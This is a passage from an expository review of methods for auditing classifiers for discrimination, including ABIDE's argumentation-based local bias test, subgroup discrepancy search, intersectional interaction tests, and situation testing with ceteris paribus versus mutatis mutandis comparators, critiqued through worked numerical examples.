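An investigator free to pick any set of people as the neighbourhood could find bias almost anywhere, or hide it. ABIDE therefore includes three *critical questions*, the term in the study of argumentation for standard challenges to a type of argument. An unfavourable answer to any of them becomes an argument that attacks both claims.

1. **Is the neighbourhood large enough?** With n people and a threshold of 30, the objection has strength (30 − n)/30. It disappears at 30 people.
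2. **Did the investigator choose it without gaps?** A neighbourhood that includes two people must include everyone in the pool who lies exactly between them. Someone who picks applicants aged 30 and 40 can't leave out a 35-year-old whose record is otherwise the same.
3. **Is it mixed enough?** ABIDE measures this by entropy, which is 1 when the two groups are equally common, 0.47 when one makes up a tenth of the neighbourhood, and 0 when one is missing. The objection is strongest at 0 and disappears above a chosen threshold.

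Ayoobi and colleagues' earlier technical report reversed the formula for the second question, so the objection would have applied to a properly chosen neighbourhood. The conference version corrects this. Both versions misprint the formula for the third question, taking the larger of two numbers where the text makes clear that the smaller is intended.

Here is an invented example. A classifier accepts 80 percent of the men in a rejected woman's neighbourhood and 40 percent of the women. The sexes are equally common and there are no gaps, so only the size of the neighbourhood is open to objection. If the size objection has strength s, the strength of the disadvantage is

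(1 − 0.4)(1 − s) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.6(1 − s) − 0.2.

| People | Men accepted | Women accepted | Size objection | Strength of disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.67 | 0 |

In effect, ABIDE shrinks the women's rejection rate and then subtracts the men's. With 10 people, the women's rate shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, the same as the men's, so the disadvantage is zero.

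This can make the strength lower when the classifier rejects every woman than when it accepts some, even if the gap is the same, and it is hard to see why it should. Suppose the classifier accepts all five men and three of the five women. The gap is still 0.4, and the strength is 0.13. If it accepts two of the five men and none of the women, the gap is again 0.4, but the strength is 0.

The size objection disappears once a neighbourhood has 30 people. That threshold is low, because chance can still produce large gaps at that size. Suppose a classifier accepts 60 percent of men and 60 percent of women overall. In a neighbourhood of 15 men and 15 women, chance would produce a gap in acceptance rates of 18 percentage points or more about a third of the time. With 50 of each, it would produce a gap of 10 points or more about as often. ABIDE doesn't test whether a gap is larger than chance would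 explain.

The size question is also about the whole neighbourhood rather than the smaller group, so only the diversity question can detect the imbalance in a neighbourhood of 198 men and 2 women, and it may not have done so in the experiments. Ayoobi and colleagues report ε = 0.01, but they use ε both for diversity and for the size of the local bias. If 0.01 was the diversity threshold, a neighbourhood with one woman among 200 people would have passed, because its entropy is 0.045. If 0.01 was the cutoff for bias, a gap of one percentage point counted as bias.

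Checking a neighbourhood for gaps protects less against selective choice of neighbours than it seems to. Ayoobi and colleagues prove that taking everyone within a fixed distance never leaves a gap, and they list Hamming distance among the measures that qualify, but it doesn't qualify for numeric attributes with more than two values. Suppose the queried individual is 30 and works 40 hours a week. Someone aged 40 who works 40 hours and someone aged 30 who works 50 hours are both at Hamming distance 1. A person aged 35 who works 45 hours lies exactly between them but is at distance 2, so including everyone within distance 1 leaves a gap. Also, with a dozen attributes almost nobody lies exactly between two other people, so an investigator could pick neighbours selectively and still pass the check. Fixing the rule for choosing neighbours before looking at any decisions would be a better safeguard.

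### Combining several neighbourhoods

Since the choice of k can change the result, ABIDE can use several neighbourhoods at once. A final claim, that the classifier is biased against the group, starts with a score of 0. Any disadvantage found in a neighbourhood supports this claim, and any advantage attacks it. In the invented example, the neighbourhoods of 100 and 10 people together give a score of 1 − (1 − 0.40)(1 − 0) = 0.40, so including the smaller one does not change the score.

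Agreement between neighbourhoods raises the total. For example, three neighbourhoods with a disadvantage of 0.40 each give a total of 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. Ayoobi and colleagues use the nearest 50, 100 and 200 people, so the nearest 50 are in all three neighbourhoods and ABIDE counts their decisions three times. The calculation would make sense if the neighbourhoods were separate samples of people, but with this overlap the 0.78 is not much better evidence than the 0.40.

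### Tests with planted biases

Ayoobi and colleagues compared ABIDE with the 2024 method of Waller and colleagues on the three planted biases mentioned earlier, all in the Adult data. One classifier rejects all women, and another rejects only Black women. The third is a logistic regression with an extra rule that rejects a woman if the regression's original decisions show a bias against women in her neighbourhood.

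In the table, accuracy is the share of all cases that a method judged correctly, and recall is the share of the biased cases that it found. Times are in seconds.

| Classifier rejects | Neighbours | ABIDE: accuracy | recall | time | 2024 method: accuracy | recall | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 28.22 |
| All women | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.47 |
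| All women | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97.81 |
| Black women | 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.28 |
| Black women | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.99 |
| Black women | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.44 |
| Women, if locally biased | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 30.66 |
| Women, if locally biased | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.96 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 49.45 |
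| Women, if locally biased | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.07 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 97.16 |

With neighbourhoods of 50, 100 and 200 combined, ABIDE was right about every case for all three classifiers.

ABIDE is faster than the older method because its graph has seven arguments per neighbourhood, however many people the neighbourhood contains, while the older method's graph grows as neighbours add new attribute values.

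The advantage in accuracy is less clear. On the classifier that rejects all women, the two methods had the same accuracy and recall at every neighbourhood size. Both probably failed when a woman's nearest neighbours included no men, because there were then no men to compare with the women.

The older method looks for single attributes, so it scored zero on the classifier that rejects Black women. ABIDE's definitions also compare one group with everyone else, so it isn't obvious how it found a combination. Ayoobi and colleagues either specified Black women as the group to check or counted a finding about race or sex alone as correct, but they don't say which. If they specified the group, ABIDE was given the answer that the older method had to find.

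That test was also small and one-sided. Black women are about one person in twenty in Adult, so a random sample of 1,000 would include around 50. This classifier rejects only Black women, so a test on rejected people contains only cases of bias, and a method that always reported bias would have perfect accuracy. The older method's accuracy of zero fits this reading, but the appendix reports that 8 percent of ABIDE's detections with ten neighbours were false alarms, which is possible only if the test included some cases without bias.

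The third classifier is the weakest test because ABIDE's own measure defines which women the classifier is biased against. A perfect score therefore shows that the program computes local bias correctly, but not that local bias is the right thing to measure.

### Counts without a known answer

Ayoobi and colleagues then ran both methods on 1,000 randomly chosen people from COMPAS and 1,000 from Bank Marketing. They used two classifiers for each dataset: a logistic regression trained on the data, and ChatGPT-4o, which they asked for a prediction based on each person's attributes. The table gives the number of people for whom each method reported bias.

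| Group | Regression: 2024 method | Regression: ABIDE | ChatGPT-4o: 2024 method | ChatGPT-4o: ABIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS** | | | | |
| African-American | 2 | 77 | 0 | 129 |
| Caucasian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 26 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Asian | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Native American | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other race | 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Female | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Bank Marketing** | | | | |
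| Under 25 or over 60 | 20 | 78 | 0 | 14 |
| Aged in between | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Married | 0 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Single | 4 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| Divorced | 19 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Ayoobi and colleagues suggest that ABIDE may be more sensitive to hidden bias. It reports more cases of bias against African-Americans, 77 against 2 for the regression and 129 against 0 for ChatGPT-4o. But nobody knows how many of these people the classifiers treated unfairly, so the higher counts could also come from more false alarms. They note that the result agrees with earlier findings of racial bias in COMPAS. Those findings make some bias plausible but don't confirm any of the 77 cases.

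Group size also affects these counts, since a random 1,000 people from COMPAS would include about 510 African-Americans and about 85 Hispanic people. For the regression, ABIDE therefore reported bias against roughly 15 percent of each group, and the counts of 77 and 13 differ because the groups differ in size. For ChatGPT-4o the rates differ too, at about 25 percent of African-Americans and 1 percent of Hispanic people.

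Individual cases give ABIDE better support. In one African-American defendant's neighbourhood of 200 people, the regression gave a favourable prediction to 47 percent of African-Americans and 85 percent of everyone else. ABIDE reported bias and the older method didn't. In another case, the older method reported bias against a woman, though the rates in her neighbourhood were 84 percent for women and 83 percent for men. If her sex had been the main obstacle, we would expect women nearby to do worse than men. These examples are good evidence that the older method raises false alarms, but weaker evidence for ABIDE, because a gap of 38 points could still come from criminal records or age.

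A local comparison can differ greatly from an overall one. In one Bank Marketing case, the favourable rate in the neighbourhood was 48 percent for married people and 94 percent for the others, although married people have the negative label least often in the data as a whole. The gap could be a bias that affects only one kind of customer, or it could come from a few unusual married people. The published figures don't include the number of married people in the neighbourhood.

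### Having to name the suspect

Waller and colleagues' method considers every attribute in the records, whereas ABIDE checks only the group that the investigator names. An investigator who uses ABIDE to ask about race and sex won't learn that a classifier penalises people with foreign degrees. This difference matters most when the people affected share an attribute that nobody has thought of as defining a group.

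*Contrastive explanations* avoid the problem if the investigator can see inside the classifier. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) turns a neural network into an argument graph, in which each neuron is an argument and each connection is an attack or a support. It then ranks all the inputs by their influence on the output. One test used a network that sorted defendants into risk categories and had a planted racial bias. The explanation for one medium-risk defendant revealed the bias. The method suits the classifier's owner or a regulator, because a rejected applicant has no access to the network's connections.

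An outside investigator could run ABIDE on every value of every attribute, then on every combination. The number of combinations grows very fast with the number of attributes, because each attribute can take any of its values or be left unspecified. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,229 subgroups in a census dataset with four protected attributes and about 56 million in one with twelve.

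*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find the combination of attributes, such as "Black and female", whose share among accepted people differs most from its share among rejected people. The search is an optimisation problem with yes-or-no choices about which values to include. Instead of checking combinations one by one, modern solvers can rule out many at once and prove that none has a larger difference than the one they return. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) makes the search available as a Python toolkit.

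The 2026 paper proves that this search finds the same subgroup as an older measure by Kearns and colleagues,

share of people in the subgroup × |overall acceptance rate − subgroup's acceptance rate|.

The first factor keeps the search from returning a group of three people who happened to be rejected, but it also favours large groups. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants. A group that makes up 2 percent of applicants and never gets accepted scores 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A group that makes up 40 percent and has an acceptance rate of 45 percent scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the search returns the second group, which is the wrong answer for a rejected applicant from the first group.

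A search over combinations also needs far more people than a neighbourhood contains. The 2025 paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true largest difference exceeds the measured one by no more than

4√((2p + log(2/δ)) / 2N),

where p is the number of yes-or-no protected attributes and N is the number of accepted or rejected people, whichever is smaller. The number of people needed grows only in proportion to p, which is a great improvement on other measures. But with two attributes, δ = 0.05 and a neighbourhood of 100 accepted and 100 rejected people, the bound is still 0.78. With twelve attributes it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The typical error is smaller than this worst case. Even so, it makes more sense to search the whole dataset for suspicious combinations and then check each one in the applicant's neighbourhood, preferably with different people.

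### When a combination is more than its parts

A low acceptance rate for Black women doesn't show that the combination of race and sex is the reason, because they may face separate penalties for race and sex. The next table gives three invented patterns of acceptance rates, in percent, for four groups of equal size.

| | Separate penalties | Only Black women rejected | Hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
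| White men | 90 | 100 | 40 |
| White women | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| Black men | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Black women | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Gap between men and women | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Gap between white and Black people | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Gap between Black women and everyone else | 33 | 100 | 27 |
| Extra cost of being a woman for Black people | 0 | 100 | 80 |

The last row subtracts the gap between white men and white women from the gap between Black men and Black women. In the first pattern, women fare 20 points worse than men whatever their race, so there is no interaction. In the hidden pattern, checking race and sex separately finds no disadvantage. If an investigator told ABIDE to check Black women, it would report a disadvantage in all three patterns, and only the last row distinguishes the first pattern from the other two.

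According to Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) in *LLM GerryMandering*, many audits mistake two separate penalties for an interaction, meaning an extra effect of having both attributes. A common test reports an interaction when people with both attributes do worse than people with only one. Any two separate penalties pass that test because they add up. Rahul and colleagues' alternative predicts each pair's result by adding the separate effects of all the attributes, and reports an interaction only if the actual result is further from the prediction than chance would explain. They built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions and tested 738 pairs of values in each. The common test reported 66.1 false interactions per dataset, and their alternative reported 0.09. When they planted real interactions, their alternative found 84 percent of them, while an improved version of the common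 test found 32 percent.

They then gave 13 open language models questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people, each with six identity attributes. On average, 3.0 percent of the pairs showed an interaction, compared with 7.1 percent under the common test. The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the largest interactions in every model. The models rated things like anxiety rather than accepting or rejecting people, so the results don't show how often classifiers penalise combinations of attributes.

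When decisions are yes-or-no, the cutoff can create an interaction between attributes. Suppose a classifier takes away one point for being Black and one for being a woman, and rejects anyone who loses two. It rejects only Black women, as in the second pattern, though it has no rule about them. A cutoff also made Eli's working hours and employer matter only together. Rahul and colleagues found a similar effect when they rounded their artificial answers to a questionnaire scale. The share of datasets with at least one false report rose to 20 percent for their method and to at least 73 percent for the published alternatives they tried. An interaction in the decisions therefore describes whom the classifier rejects, and it needn't reflect a special rule inside the classifier.

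If the investigator can query the classifier, the copying test is simpler than the methods above for a single applicant, because it takes only three queries and needs no neighbours. The investigator can change the race in a rejected Black woman's record, then the sex, then both, and see which changes reverse the decision. In the second pattern, either change alone reverses it, so she was rejected for the combination of being Black and a woman.

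### Debating the result with the person affected

Ayoobi and colleagues propose that software could use ABIDE's graph to discuss a finding with people. In their example, a system reports bias against an African-American defendant, and a user asks why. The system replies that the defendant is disadvantaged compared with 100 similar people, among whom the favourable rate is 91 percent for other races and 50 percent for African-Americans. The user points out that among the nearest 10 people, African-Americans have the higher rate, at 74 percent compared with 58 percent for other races. The system answers that 10 people are too few and not diverse enough. Two programs could also debate a finding this way, one arguing that there is bias and the other that there isn't.

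This is a better explanation than a bare score because it shows the choice of neighbourhood, which is what a sceptical reader should question. The example needs more care, though. The system's answer describes the successful African-Americans as "very few", although they are half of the African-Americans in the neighbourhood. It also mentions parole, which isn't part of the COMPAS task, and gives figures of 74 and 58 percent, which are impossible among ten people.

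More seriously, the graph can't represent the best objection to a claim of bias. A bank accused of bias would probably reply that the two groups in the neighbourhood differ in income or education. ABIDE's critical questions cover only size, gaps and diversity, so the system couldn't assess this reply. A fourth question, about whether the groups match on the other attributes, would let the system compare them and weaken the claim of bias if they differ.

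Ayoobi and colleagues left user studies to future work, and nobody seems to have published one on these debates yet. The nearest evidence is from hate-speech detection, where *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) describes a small study in which people used explanations to judge whether a model's predictions were biased. Some kinds of explanation helped, but the results also suggested a possible mismatch between how people read explanations and how automatic tests score them. We therefore can't tell from ABIDE's good scores on planted biases whether a rejected applicant would understand the debate or be better at spotting a mistaken finding.

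## Choosing the comparator for a claim of discrimination

A person who complains of discrimination has to show that the decision-maker treated them worse than a similar person outside their protected group. This similar person, who can be real or hypothetical, is called the *comparator*. Researchers disagree about how to choose one, and two reasonable choices can give opposite answers about whether the same rejection was discriminatory.

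### Situation testing with actors and with records

Situation testing began as a way of gathering evidence for court. Investigators send out pairs of actors who have the same backstory and similar looks but differ in the protected attribute, and compare the answers they get. For example, a Black couple and a white couple might ask about the same flat. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) describes a related experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs that were identical except for a typically white or typically Black name, and found evidence of discrimination in the callbacks.

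The investigators write the backstories, so the two members of a pair match on what the decision-maker sees. They can also repeat the test until chance is an unlikely explanation. But they can do neither for a decision that a bank has already made about a real applicant.

In 2011 Luong, Ruggieri and Turini replaced the actors with existing records. To test whether a bank discriminated against a rejected woman, an investigator using their method takes three steps:

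1. Find the k women and the k men whose records are closest to hers, using a distance that ignores sex.
2. Compute the gap Δp = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the share of these women whom the bank rejected and p₀ is the share of these men.
3. Flag her case if the gap is larger than a chosen threshold.

Suppose k is 15, and the bank rejected 12 of the 15 women and 6 of the 15 men. The rejection rates differ by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the investigator would flag her case at a threshold of 0.1.

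The subtraction avoids the drawback that Lenders acknowledged in looking only at a woman's male neighbours, because the gap is zero when the bank rejects similar men and women equally often. Taking k people from each group also guarantees that there are women to compare with the men, which ABIDE's single neighbourhood does not. However, the investigator may have to include less similar people to find k from the smaller group.

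Poor matches can create the appearance of discrimination. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) ran the 2011 method on 5,000 invented loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Their bank accepts anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance is more than $225,000. It never uses sex, so a man and a woman with the same salary and balance always get the same decision. Yet with k = 15 and a threshold of zero, the method flagged 55 women.

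These 55 cases arose because the men were slightly richer than the women they were supposed to match, which was enough to change the decision near the bank's cutoff. The women's groups had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, which gives a score of about $224,800, just under the cutoff. The men's groups averaged about $227,900, just over it. With k = 250, the matches were less close and the method flagged 204 women. Using actors with a shared backstory would have avoided this problem.

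### What to match on

The investigator must also decide which attributes to include in the distance measure. *Anti-discrimination learning* (Zhang and Wu, 2017) uses the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a higher proportion of men than of women. Within individual departments the data slightly favoured women, but women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. An investigator who left the department out of the distance measure would therefore compare rejected women with men who had applied to less competitive departments.

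Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, use a causal graph to choose which attributes to compare. An arrow from one attribute to another in this graph means that the first influences the second. They measure how similar two people are using the graph and an estimate of how strongly each attribute affects the decision. In the Berkeley case, department would get a large weight. Lenders and Calders tried to learn such weights from past decisions without a graph.

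Another approach is to match people by *propensity score*, the estimated chance that someone with a given record belongs to the protected group. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) applies this to several real datasets. Adjusting for other differences between the groups made the estimated effect of group membership larger in some cases and smaller in others. Zhang and Wu object that propensity scores can make an estimate worse. Whether they help depends on which attributes go into the score, and choosing those attributes requires knowledge or assumptions about what causes what, beyond the data itself.

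### Counting bias in both directions

*From Laws to Algorithms* (Iritie and Lenders, 2024) builds on the score that Lenders and Calders proposed in 2021, restoring the subtraction that score left out and adding a second score. The first score, called discrimination, applies to a rejected person from the disadvantaged group. It is the acceptance rate of nearby people in the favoured group minus the acceptance rate of nearby people in the person's own group. The second score, called favouritism, applies to an accepted person from the favoured group. It is the rejection rate of nearby people in the disadvantaged group minus the rejection rate of nearby people in the favoured group.

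The two formulas give the same number for the same neighbourhood, because the share rejected is one minus the share accepted. They differ only in whose neighbourhood the investigator looks at. Checking both neighbourhoods is still worthwhile, because the people who gained from a bias may not resemble the people who lost by it. A negative score means that the favoured group did worse.

Iritie and Lenders also replace the k nearest people with everyone inside a fixed distance, and give no score to anyone whose gap could easily be due to chance. They tested this on COMPAS, treating the commercial tool's medium and high risk scores as the negative decision. Theirs is one of the few studies of a decision somebody actually used. Only about 12 percent of the eligible people got a score from their method. 17 percent had no close neighbours, 44 percent had too few for the statistical test, and 27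 percent had gaps that weren't significant.

The method flagged 221 Black defendants, while the 2021 score flagged none because its rule set the threshold at 1.12, above the scale's maximum of 1. The average score of 0.31 overstates the typical gap because it leaves out everyone whose gap was too small to be significant.

One of the two attributes weighted most heavily in the matching was a column called "is_recid", which Iritie and Lenders describe as the person's prior offences. In ProPublica's files, it records whether the person was charged again *after* the tool scored them. This information wasn't available at the time of scoring, so defendants who match on it may not have been similar then.

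### Two comparators for one woman

Every method above looks for a man whose record resembles the woman's. Nora, an invented applicant, earns $36,000 in a job for which her employer pays men $42,000. Her bank's classifier uses only salary and accepts anyone who earns at least $40,000. It rejects both Nora and Omar, who earns $36,000 elsewhere, but accepts Paul, who does the same job as Nora and earns $42,000.

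If Omar is the comparator, the bank treated Nora just as it treats men, but if Paul is, it treated her worse. Álvarez and Ruggieri call Omar the *ceteris paribus* comparator (everything except the protected attribute stays equal) and Paul the *mutatis mutandis* comparator (whatever needs to change with that attribute changes too).

The case for Omar rests on these premises:

1. Nora's complaint is about what the bank did, and the bank didn't set her salary.
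2. A bank has good reason to care about salary, whatever caused it, because borrowers repay loans out of the money they actually have.
3. So a fair comparison holds salary fixed and changes only sex.

The case for Paul starts from a different question, which is what would have happened to Nora if she had been a man:

1. Nora's salary is partly an effect of her sex.
2. If she had been a man in the same job, her salary would have been $42,000.
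3. So a man who still earns $36,000 isn't the man Nora would have been, and comparing her with him treats the unequal pay as if it were a fact about her merits.

The strongest objection to using Omar as the comparator is that, because he is an exact match, a classifier that ignores sex automatically passes the test, however much harm its other inputs do. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, calls this the "twin test". She treats giving the same prediction to twins who differ only in sex as necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

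The bank can object to Paul as the comparator because lending to Nora as if she earned $42,000 wouldn't give her the extra $6,000 to repay with. It can also say that it was her employer who wronged her. And it is hard to know where the adjustments should stop. As a man, Nora might have chosen a different subject, job or city, and the more of this we change, the less the comparator has to do with her.

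Comparing Nora with Omar shows that the bank gave her sex no weight of its own, while comparing her with Paul shows that she was refused the loan because of unequal pay. The two sides can agree on all the facts in Nora's case and still disagree about which of these two findings a claim of discrimination should be about.

Álvarez and Ruggieri don't say that either comparator is wrong. They think a comparator like Omar suits cases where the decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself, or where what is being measured has no connection with that attribute. Their example is an orchestra that auditions musicians behind a screen. The screen hides the musician's sex but not the playing, and nobody needs to adjust the sound. Removing names from CVs does less, because the school and hobbies listed may still depend on race or sex. If the other attributes have no connection with the protected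 one, the two comparators are the same person.

In the paper's example, a university refuses Clara tenure because she has published only 12 papers. Mike also has 12 and didn't get tenure, while Vincent has 18 and did. Research on academic careers finds that having children reduces mothers' working time more than fathers'. Clara is a mother and might otherwise have published as much as Vincent, so perhaps he is the better comparison. This is persuasive, but it depends on Clara being a mother as well as a woman. A model that recorded only sex would adjust the publication counts of Clara and a woman without children by the same amount, which would be too little to offset the effect of motherhood on Clara's output.

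Some critics reject both comparators. According to Álvarez and Ruggieri, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that race shapes so much of a person's life that it makes no sense to imagine a white person who is otherwise identical to a Black one. Álvarez and Ruggieri accept this as an objection to comparators like Omar. Kohler-Hausmann also distrusts any attempt to measure "the effect of race" with a causal model. They reply that she offers no other way to test a claim. That is a fair complaint, since they build such tests, but it doesn't show that she is wrong.

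### Generating the person who would have been

Paul happened to exist. Usually nobody can point to the man a woman would have been, so Alvarez and Ruggieri generate him, using a method they first proposed in a 2023 paper also called *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. It needs a *structural causal model*, which is a set of equations saying how each attribute depends on others and on a personal remainder that the model doesn't explain. For Nora, the equations might be

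salary = 40,000 − 6,000 × (1 if a woman, 0 if a man) + U₁,

savings = 0.1 × salary + U₂.

Nora earns $36,000 and has $5,000 in savings. Her structural counterfactual takes three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Work out her personal remainders. The first equation predicts $34,000 for a woman, so U₁ is 2,000. A tenth of her salary is $3,600, so U₂ is 1,400.
2. **Action.** Change her sex to male in the equations.
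3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything else with the same remainders. The salary becomes $42,000, and the savings become 4,200 + 1,400 = $5,600.

Nothing here requires the decision to change, whereas a counterfactual explanation must reverse it.

The rest of the procedure is the same as in situation testing, except that the investigator compares the k women closest to Nora's actual record with the k men closest to her counterfactual record. The women will earn about $36,000 and the men about $42,000. The gap in rejection rates is again Δp = p₁ − p₀.

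Alvarez and Ruggieri attach a confidence level to the gap. At 95 percent, they call a case significant if

Δp − 1.645 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / k)

is greater than the threshold, which they set at zero. In the earlier case, with 12 of 15 women and 6 of 15 men rejected, this is 0.4 − 0.27 = 0.13, so the gap is significant. With 4 of 5 women and 2 of 5 men, the gap is the same but the result is −0.07, and it isn't.

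The formula fails at the extremes. If the bank rejected all the women and none of the men, the square root is zero, so the gap counts as significant even with one woman and one man. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that exact methods exist for small samples, but didn't use them in these experiments. The formula also treats the neighbours' decisions like coin tosses, so it can't detect a bad match. The 2011 method flagged 55 women because their male neighbours were slightly richer, and the gap was significant for 44 of them.

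### How many cases each method found

In the invented loan data, Alvarez and Ruggieri added a penalty that lowered women's salaries by $15,000 on average and their balances by several thousand dollars. Their second dataset comes from a survey of 21,790 applicants to US law schools. They wrote an admissions rule that adds 0.6 times an applicant's college grade average to 0.4 times their LSAT score and admits the 505 people whose total is above 20.8. Neither the loan rule nor the admissions rule uses race or sex.

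The table shows how many cases each method found. The rows marked "counterfactual alone" use no neighbours and count rejected people whose own counterfactual the rule would accept. This is the test of *counterfactual fairness* that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017.

| Claim | Method | k = 15 | k = 50 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, sex | Situation testing | 55 | 84 | 204 |
| | Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 342 | 534 |
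| | Counterfactual alone | 376 | 376 | 376 |
| Law school, race | Situation testing | 33 | 61 | 78 |
| | Counterfactual situation testing | 256 | 337 | 503 |
| | Counterfactual alone | 231 | 231 | 231 |
| Law school, sex | Situation testing | 77 | 229 | 484 |
| | Counterfactual situation testing | 78 | 253 | 493 |
| | Counterfactual alone | 56 | 56 | 56 |

The 233 loan cases that only the counterfactual version found at k = 15 show the difference between Omar and Paul clearly. On average, the bank had rejected 92 percent of the women near the complainant and 99 percent of the men near her, but only 5 percent of the men near her counterfactual.

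Alvarez and Ruggieri present the higher counts as an advantage, but as with ABIDE, some of the cases could be false alarms. The loan data allow a check, because the penalties were planted and the causal model is therefore right. The bank rejected 376 women whom it would have accepted without the penalty. At k = 250 the method flagged 534 cases, so at least 158 of them were not rejections caused by the penalty.

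Some of those extra cases may be women who got the loan, since the method tests every woman in the data. In one version, Alvarez and Ruggieri add the woman to the group of similar women and her counterfactual to the group of similar men. At k = 15, this version flagged all 376 women and another 44, whom they cite as evidence that a classifier can discriminate while being counterfactually fair. But the men's groups for these 44 contained no rejections, so the bank accepted all of the women's counterfactuals. Any of the 44 women it had rejected would have been among the 376, so it must have accepted them all, and they had no rejection to explain.

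Even if the counterfactual alone gives the right answer, Alvarez and Ruggieri argue for using neighbours as well, because a court wants to know whether a case belongs to a pattern. A single case can't show this, just as one toss can't show whether a coin is fair. This is a good reason when the decision-maker is a person or the investigator can't query the classifier. It is weaker when the investigator can query a deterministic classifier, which gives the same answer about the same record every time.

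The law school results for sex are different. Situation testing and its counterfactual version found almost the same number of cases, and at k = 25, which Álvarez and Ruggieri also tried in *Mutatis Mutandis*, situation testing found more (117 against 106). This is because sex has a much smaller effect than race on the admissions score in the estimated equations. Being white instead of non-white adds 0.22 to an applicant's grade average and 4.64 to their LSAT score, which raises the admissions score by about 2.0. Being a man instead of a woman lowers the grade average by 0.13 and adds 0.61 to the LSAT score, which raises the admissions score by only about 0.17. A woman's counterfactual is therefore almost the same as her real record, and most of the cases probably come from loose matches near the cutoff.

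The adjustment in these equations is a group average, so every non-white applicant gets the same 4.64 extra points, whether they went to a struggling school or an expensive one. Only the personal remainder carries over what was unusual about the applicant. The counterfactual score can even be impossible to achieve, since an applicant who scored 45 gets 49.64, above the scale's maximum of 48.

### Race and sex together

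A non-white woman could bring a claim in two ways. For *multiple* discrimination, Alvarez and Ruggieri run the test once for race and once for sex, and require a gap in both tests. For *intersectional* discrimination, they create a new attribute, being a non-white woman, and run the test once, comparing her with everyone who isn't one.

At k = 15, the first procedure found 8 cases and the second found 130. At k = 250, they found 40 and 199. The paper presents this as the first evidence for legal scholars' warning that looking for multiple discrimination misses intersectional discrimination.

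Among the women whom only the combined test found, the test for race gave average rejection rates of 93 percent for non-white neighbours and 23 percent for the white comparison group. The corresponding rates in the test for sex were 96 and 94 percent. So race made most of the difference and sex made hardly any, and the first procedure missed these women because it requires evidence of discrimination on both grounds. That is unjust, since someone shouldn't lose a claim about race because they don't also have one about sex. But the combined test, like ABIDE's check on Black women, doesn't show whether being both non-white and female put them at a further disadvantage.

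The combined counterfactual is also ambiguous. If Nora weren't a non-white woman, she might be a white woman, a white man or a non-white man, and these could have quite different salaries. Alvarez and Ruggieri say this makes the comparison more random, and they leave open how to model it.

### If the parties dispute the causal model

The main objection to counterfactual situation testing is that the result depends on equations that the other side can dispute. Suppose Nora's bank argues that half of the $6,000 pay gap comes from differences in experience that have nothing to do with sex. Her counterfactual then earns $39,000 instead of $42,000, and the bank would reject him too. The men around him mostly earn less than $40,000, so the gap in rejection rates almost disappears. The confidence level can't settle this dispute, because it only accounts for chance among the neighbours and assumes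 the equations are correct.

Using the equations also requires assuming that no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the attributes. Alvarez and Ruggieri call this assumption especially deceptive because it is hard to test. In the law school model, it means counting the whole difference in LSAT scores between white and non-white applicants of the same sex as an effect of race.

Proponents of the causal model reply that nobody has a ground truth about human behaviour, so it matters more that the parties and outside experts agree on the model than that it is the true one. They add that writing down the equations at least makes everyone's assumptions visible, and that the older method has the same weakness, because people dispute what makes two applicants similar just as much as they dispute what causes what.

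The point about visibility is good, because someone who picks Omar as the comparator has also taken a view about Nora's salary, but no equation shows it. Relying on agreement is less convincing, because Nora and her bank want different answers and each can work out which equations would give the answer they want. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that several models may fit the same data, and leave that case to future work.

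An investigator could avoid part of the problem by asking how much being a woman must have lowered Nora's pay for her claim to hold. Her male counterfactual gets the loan if he earns at least $40,000, so the gap must be at least $4,000 a year. The two sides can then argue about the size of that gap, and evidence from her employer's payroll might settle it. If her claim holds under every model that anyone seriously defends, the investigator doesn't have to choose between the models.

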